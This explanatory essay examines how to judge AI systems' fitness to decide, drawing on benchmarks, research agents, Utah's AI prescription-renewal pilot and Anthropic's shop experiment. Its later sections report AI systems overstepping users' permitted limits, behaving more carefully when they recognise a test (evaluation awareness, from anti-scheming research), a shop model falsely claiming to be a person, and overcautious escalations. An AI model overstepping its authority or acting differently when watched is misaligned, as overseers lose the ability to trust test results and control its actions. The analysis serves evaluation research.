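A replacement benchmark may have similar faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, but the news site NeuronFeed reports that the company later found serious flaws in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Medical exams could mark correct answers wrong for the same reason, for instance if the answer key accepts only one of several suitable drugs.

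### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (systems that plan and carry out long series of actions) on work that only an expert can judge, unlike programming problems, which have tests. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

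The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. Kirgis's team stepped in only to work around a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Eleven colleagues had predicted how the agents would fail. About nine expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen.

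Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had sensible initial ideas, similar to the authors' own, but gave them up after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time arguing that the thing it was looking for didn't exist. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

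The agents could ask an AI reviewer for an opinion. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the complaints that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. One human reviewer observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

This resembles the hasty diagnoses in the abdominal pain study, although Claude Opus 4.8 is a far more capable model than Llama 2. The agents could carry out nearly every step but were bad at judging when they had done enough. A system that advises on amputations might similarly order the right scan, read it correctly and then settle for the first plan it considered, and none of the engineering tests would reveal this.

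When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model also ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It managed its budget badly in a different way, by spending all $3,000 in just over two days. But the researchers found no significant cheating by any of the agents, which mostly dropped exciting claims when the evidence didn't support them.

The agents had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't report that they had failed to answer the question. No human researchers attempted the same questions in six days. The original papers took months of work, so the deadline may explain some of the difference in quality. But the agents left some of their budgets unspent, which suggests that more time wouldn't have helped much.

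### How much an expert's verdict is worth

Expert reviewers often disagree about the same research. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

The software maintainers weren't consistent either. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

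This adjustment assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, and let *g* be the share of a model's patches that are good. Then

0.68*g* + 0.10(1 − *g*) = 0.34,

which gives *g* = 0.24/0.58, or about 41%. An evaluator who wants an accurate figure therefore needs to include work that is known to be bad as well as work that is known to be good.

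Reviewers may also judge work differently if they know that an AI system produced it. The experts in the research study knew it had. They had also already answered the questions in their own way, and they coauthored the study that reported their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves out of control. The reviews are published, and many of the faults are easy to confirm. For instance, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. But bias could still have turned a weak rejection into a strong one.

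Hiding the author is better but doesn't always work. The maintainers could have recognised habits typical of AI-written code, or remembered the human patches, which their projects had already merged. The choice of reviewers also matters. A blind conference reviewer may know little about the question, while someone who has spent months on it will notice a shallow answer but may prefer their own method.

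Small samples are harder to avoid, because good experts are expensive. If agents of this kind wrote an acceptable paper half the time, both papers would still be rejected one time in four, so the study can't usefully estimate how often such agents succeed. Its logs are better evidence, because they record how the agents failed at each stage, which an automatic score would have left out.

### Succeeding every time

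A system can produce one piece of work that an expert approves and still be unreliable. If it handles 90% of cases correctly and its errors are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of handling eight in a row correctly. To raise that chance to 90%, it would have to handle 98.7% of cases correctly.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can discard the failures. A system that succeeds half the time has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, which is fine for a programmer who can check all eight and keep the one that works. If the attempts are decisions about eight patients, the relevant number is the chance that all eight succeed, which is 0.4%.

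Errors are often not independent. A system might handle nine kinds of patient perfectly and always fail with a tenth. Such errors are easier to manage than random ones if someone identifies the kind of patient the system fails with and sends those patients to a doctor.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* combines reliability with task difficulty, measured by how long a task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and a curve fitted to the results relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

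In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was only about three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. If both numbers lie on one curve of this type, the odds of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours are roughly

(16/*t*)^0.83.

The curve can also be extended to the success rates that a hospital would want.

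| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 95% | about 27 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and METR considers its tasks too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. If the true 50% horizon is longer and the 80% horizon is three hours, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon is shorter than four minutes. The times come from software tasks, so they don't transfer to medicine. But a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours can still fail often on much shorter tasks.

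A horizon also depends on how success is judged. METR calculated 50% horizons for the five models in its follow-up, once from the automatic tests and once from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Automatic tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
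| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last, largely because the maintainers disliked the quality of its code. These estimates are rough because the problems don't vary much in length. The order of the lower four may not mean much, but the large drop for the four newer models is more certain.

Expert review is too slow to establish high reliability for many systems. By the rule of three, a system must handle about 300 independent cases without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1%. If an expert takes 20 minutes to judge each case, reviewing one system takes 100 hours. Measuring how often experts disagree requires a second expert, which would double the work.

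## AI systems observed making real decisions

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first state-approved one of its kind in the country. State and federal law don't technically allow such a program, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its own requirements and that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene. Doctronic, the company behind the system, had offered the state a test result as a reason to trust the system.

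### The evidence Doctronic offered

Doctronic's proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, both sides signed in October 2025. The proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that compared the system with board-certified clinicians. The system's treatment plans agreed with the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnoses agreed in 81%. Two of the study's authors run Doctronic.

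None of these cases was a prescription renewal. Urgent-care patients come in with a new problem, such as a sore throat, but a patient renewing a blood pressure drug may feel fine while their kidneys are failing. The system and the clinician differed on the plan in only 4 of the 500 cases but on the diagnosis in 95, so in at least 91 cases they agreed on the plan despite different diagnoses. This could happen if many urgent-care complaints get the same treatment whatever their cause, or if the study counted loosely similar plans as a match. Either way, the 99.2% agreement on plans is weak evidence of how well the system tells patients apart.

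Agreement can also be high because one answer is nearly always right. If doctors would renew 95 of every 100 prescriptions, a system that renewed all of them would agree with the doctors 95% of the time and miss every patient who needed a change. A system has to recognize those five patients to show that it understands the risks.

### What the system may decide

Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a record of what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

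The system's authority is meant to grow in stages. A doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and after it reaches the pharmacy for the next 1,000. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement names the key measures, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

The agreement lists 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the agreement's list includes metformin, which the memorandum itself gives as an example of a drug for which a doctor would want recent kidney results. The dispensing record doesn't contain these results. The system can ask patients whether they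 have had their blood tests, but they may not know the results.

The first stage also covers few patients for such a long list of drugs. If the system approves 180 of the first 250 patients and doctors find no serious error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.7% on its serious error rate. That limit applies to the average across all the drugs, with roughly one approval per drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a more demanding plan, with 250 reviews for each class of medication, but the signed agreement specifies 250 patients.

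### The results from the first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarizes results the state published in May 2026. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The system passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and the reviewers called 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

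Assuming that all the escalations were for clinical reasons, 100 requests would divide roughly as follows.

| | First doctor satisfied with renewal | First doctor wanted more |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| System passed the case to a doctor | 9 | 19 |

The system's measured sensitivity depends heavily on whose judgment is the reference standard. If the first doctor was right, about 25 of the 100 requests needed a doctor's attention, and the system identified 19 of them, a sensitivity of about 75%. If a renewal counts as wrong only when both doctors objected, the system missed about two such requests, and its sensitivity was about 90%.

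The 97% figure favours the system because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. If the first doctors had objected at random, the second doctors should have approved about 91% of the disputed renewals. They approved about two-thirds, so at least some of the objections probably had a real basis.

The doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a patient's fall last month, the reviewer might never learn of it and could reasonably agree with the renewal. A written exam has the same weakness. The state has started an independent review, which will help with the conflict of interest but not with the missing information unless the reviewers also question the patients or read their full records.

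According to Fierce Healthcare, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing the overly cautious decisions. That would spare patients needless delays, but it would probably also approve renewals for more patients who should have seen a doctor. The agreement rates measured before the change would no longer describe the system in use.

### What the doctors and the state say

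The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April it asked for an immediate suspension. The board wrote that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without this may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians adds that doctors sometimes discover that a condition is getting worse when a patient requests a refill.

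These objections concern alternatives as much as risks. Doctronic's system can only renew a prescription or call a doctor, so it never has to choose between two drugs. But it can't judge well when to call a doctor unless it notices when a different drug might now be better. Agreement that a renewal is acceptable doesn't test this, since an acceptable renewal can still be worse than a change.

Utah refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials reply that a doctor still approves every renewal and that the system must escalate complex or conflicting cases. They also compare the system with ordinary practice, in which Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record alone and busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review. The memorandum cites a survey that found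 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so for some patients the realistic alternative to the system is running out of medicine.

That is a good reply to anyone who would reject the system only because it lacks a complete medical record, but it isn't evidence that the system is fit to decide. The memorandum also concedes that missing information does the most harm in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers, and that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, which isn't possible in a text conversation. It recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their records. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring laboratory results and doctors' visits for several other drugs. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the state kept the program but dropped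 two drugs.

The results for the two drugs are more instructive than the agreement figures, because experts considering what could go wrong with particular medicines found a problem that did not show up in the 99.2% agreement on urgent-care visits.

According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a second renewal pilot, run by a company called Legion, must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short if the two companies count agreement in the same way. But if doctors agree with each other less often than these marks require, even an excellent system will fail, or will pass only because reviewers have become used to approving what it recommends. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sensibly expects companies to report the system's rate of disagreement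 with doctors alongside a measured rate of disagreement between doctors.

### An AI system runs a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, wider authority over something less important, a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month, the model decided what to stock, set prices, found suppliers and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work.

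The model was good at finding suppliers, including for an unusual brand of Dutch chocolate milk, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For a day or so it also claimed to be a person who could deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

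The model's clearest failure of judgement was its handling of discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the model agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

A test of business knowledge would almost certainly have missed the model's mistakes in running the shop. If an exam had asked whether a shop should give discounts to nearly all its customers, the model would have said no. It did say no when a customer raised the point, but it gave a discount the next time someone asked politely. An exam question also supplies the cost of the goods, whereas in the shop the model had to realize that it didn't know the cost and look it up before naming a price.

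Anthropic reported a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and shops in other cities. Weeks in which the business sold at a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to requiring the model to check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. A second AI agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

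The newer models still made errors that a manager should not make. One was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until someone mentioned that American law has banned onion futures trading since 1958. It also offered an employee security work at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The model may well have known both laws, but nobody had asked it about them.

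Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The customers were also unusual because many enjoyed trying to trick the shop. Still, if checklists were as important as Anthropic thinks, the shop's competence came partly from the procedures around the model. If a hospital added, removed or changed such checks after testing a model, it would be using a system it hadn't tested.

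### Success with a person's help

Some of the most capable AI systems are used inside the companies that make them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

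Suppose the system succeeds at 60 of 100 such tasks, and people intervene in 33 of those 60. The overall success rate is 60%, but the system succeeds alone in only 27 tasks. Its success rate without help could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, because some interventions rescue a failing project while others only save time or express a preference. To measure that rate, someone would have to leave a random sample of tasks alone and see how they ended.

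This is a minor problem in a research laboratory, where a person is available and a failed experiment costs mostly money. It matters more if a hospital treats the success rate as a reason to run the system without a person available. A system that needs help half the time might be safe if it requests help when it needs it. A count of interventions doesn't show whether the system requested help or a researcher happened to notice a problem.

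### Ability and authority

An AI system can be very good at a task and bad at judging whether it has the authority to do it. Similarly, a junior surgeon may be able to amputate a foot but has no right to do so without the patient's consent. Her skill is separate from her respect for that limit, and a hospital needs both.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what its users had permitted it to do.

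A high exam score could not have predicted this, because answering multiple-choice questions gives a system no opportunity to exceed its authority. The usual four abilities don't cover it well either. They were designed for patients, whose authority over their own bodies isn't in question, so a standard for systems that decide for others must also require the system to make only the decisions it has been given. The Utah agreement includes a similar requirement in its list of permitted drugs and its ban on changing doses.

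The news report gives only a general finding, so it is hard to tell how often the model failed or how serious the failures were. But the finding is more credible than most company statements about safety, because OpenAI gave up a product launch to act on it. It also supports the case for testing, since OpenAI found the problem before release by testing for that specific behaviour.

### Systems that recognize a test

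An AI system may recognize a test and behave differently in it, a problem called evaluation awareness. Similarly, drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so the speeds it records are a poor guide to how they drive elsewhere. The AI system may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it may have learned in training that certain kinds of situations call for careful behaviour.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, measured how often a model's written reasoning included remarks showing that it thought it was being tested. Over one experimental training run, this rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases. The researchers also altered the reasoning to add or remove these remarks. The models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested than when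 they didn't, so the belief itself seems to affect behaviour.

Models can also tell tests from real use when asked. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them with an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated set of tests. These numbers come from different models and methods, so they don't form a trend. They also reflect only what a model writes, and a model might react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

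For a simple knowledge test, this probably matters little. The safest drug for a patient with kidney failure is the same whether or not the question comes from an examiner. The risk is greater for tests of what a system tends to do, such as whether it asks for a missing result or stays within its authority. Imagine a system that oversteps in 1% of cases when it recognizes a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 80% of the test cases, the measured rate is

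0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%,

while the rate in use, where it suspects nothing, is 10%.

### What observation can't show

Watching a system at work avoids much of this difficulty, because the cases are real. But judging whether the system is fit to decide also requires knowing what would have happened without it. The Utah pilot has no comparison group. If patients who use the system take their medicine more regularly, it may have helped them, or people who renew their prescriptions online may already be more conscientious. The state acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" among users in its memorandum. Utah could learn more by randomly assigning eligible requests to either the system or a doctor.

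Incident reports are also hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions the system made. Three errors in 100 renewals would be alarming, but three in 100,000 might be better than doctors manage. Some errors may also go unreported. A patient who becomes dizzy two months after a renewal may never connect the dizziness with the drug. In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public, and no robust evidence of benefits yet.

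Companies usually choose what to publish about their own systems, and a shop's amusing losses are easier to write about than quiet overcharging. Utah's reporting is less selective than most because the agreement requires monthly reports of both approvals and denials. The state has also recruited outside evaluators for its newer pilots, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

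Human supervision protects patients, but it also hides what the system would have done alone. Suppose the system wrongly approves 2% of renewals and doctors catch nine out of ten of these errors. On average, 250 renewals would include five wrong approvals, and 0.5 would reach patients. There would be about a 60% chance that none did, in which case the record would look perfect. If doctors stopped checking renewals beforehand, all five would reach patients.

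Later spot checks might not reveal the change quickly. If the system made 1,000 renewals a month with the same 2% error rate, 20 would be wrong, but a 5% sample of 50 renewals would have a 36% chance of including none of them. The doctors' reviews before renewals are issued are therefore the most valuable evidence the pilot will produce, provided the state counts each error a doctor caught as an error by the system. These reviews would be even more valuable if the doctors made their own decisions before seeing the system's.
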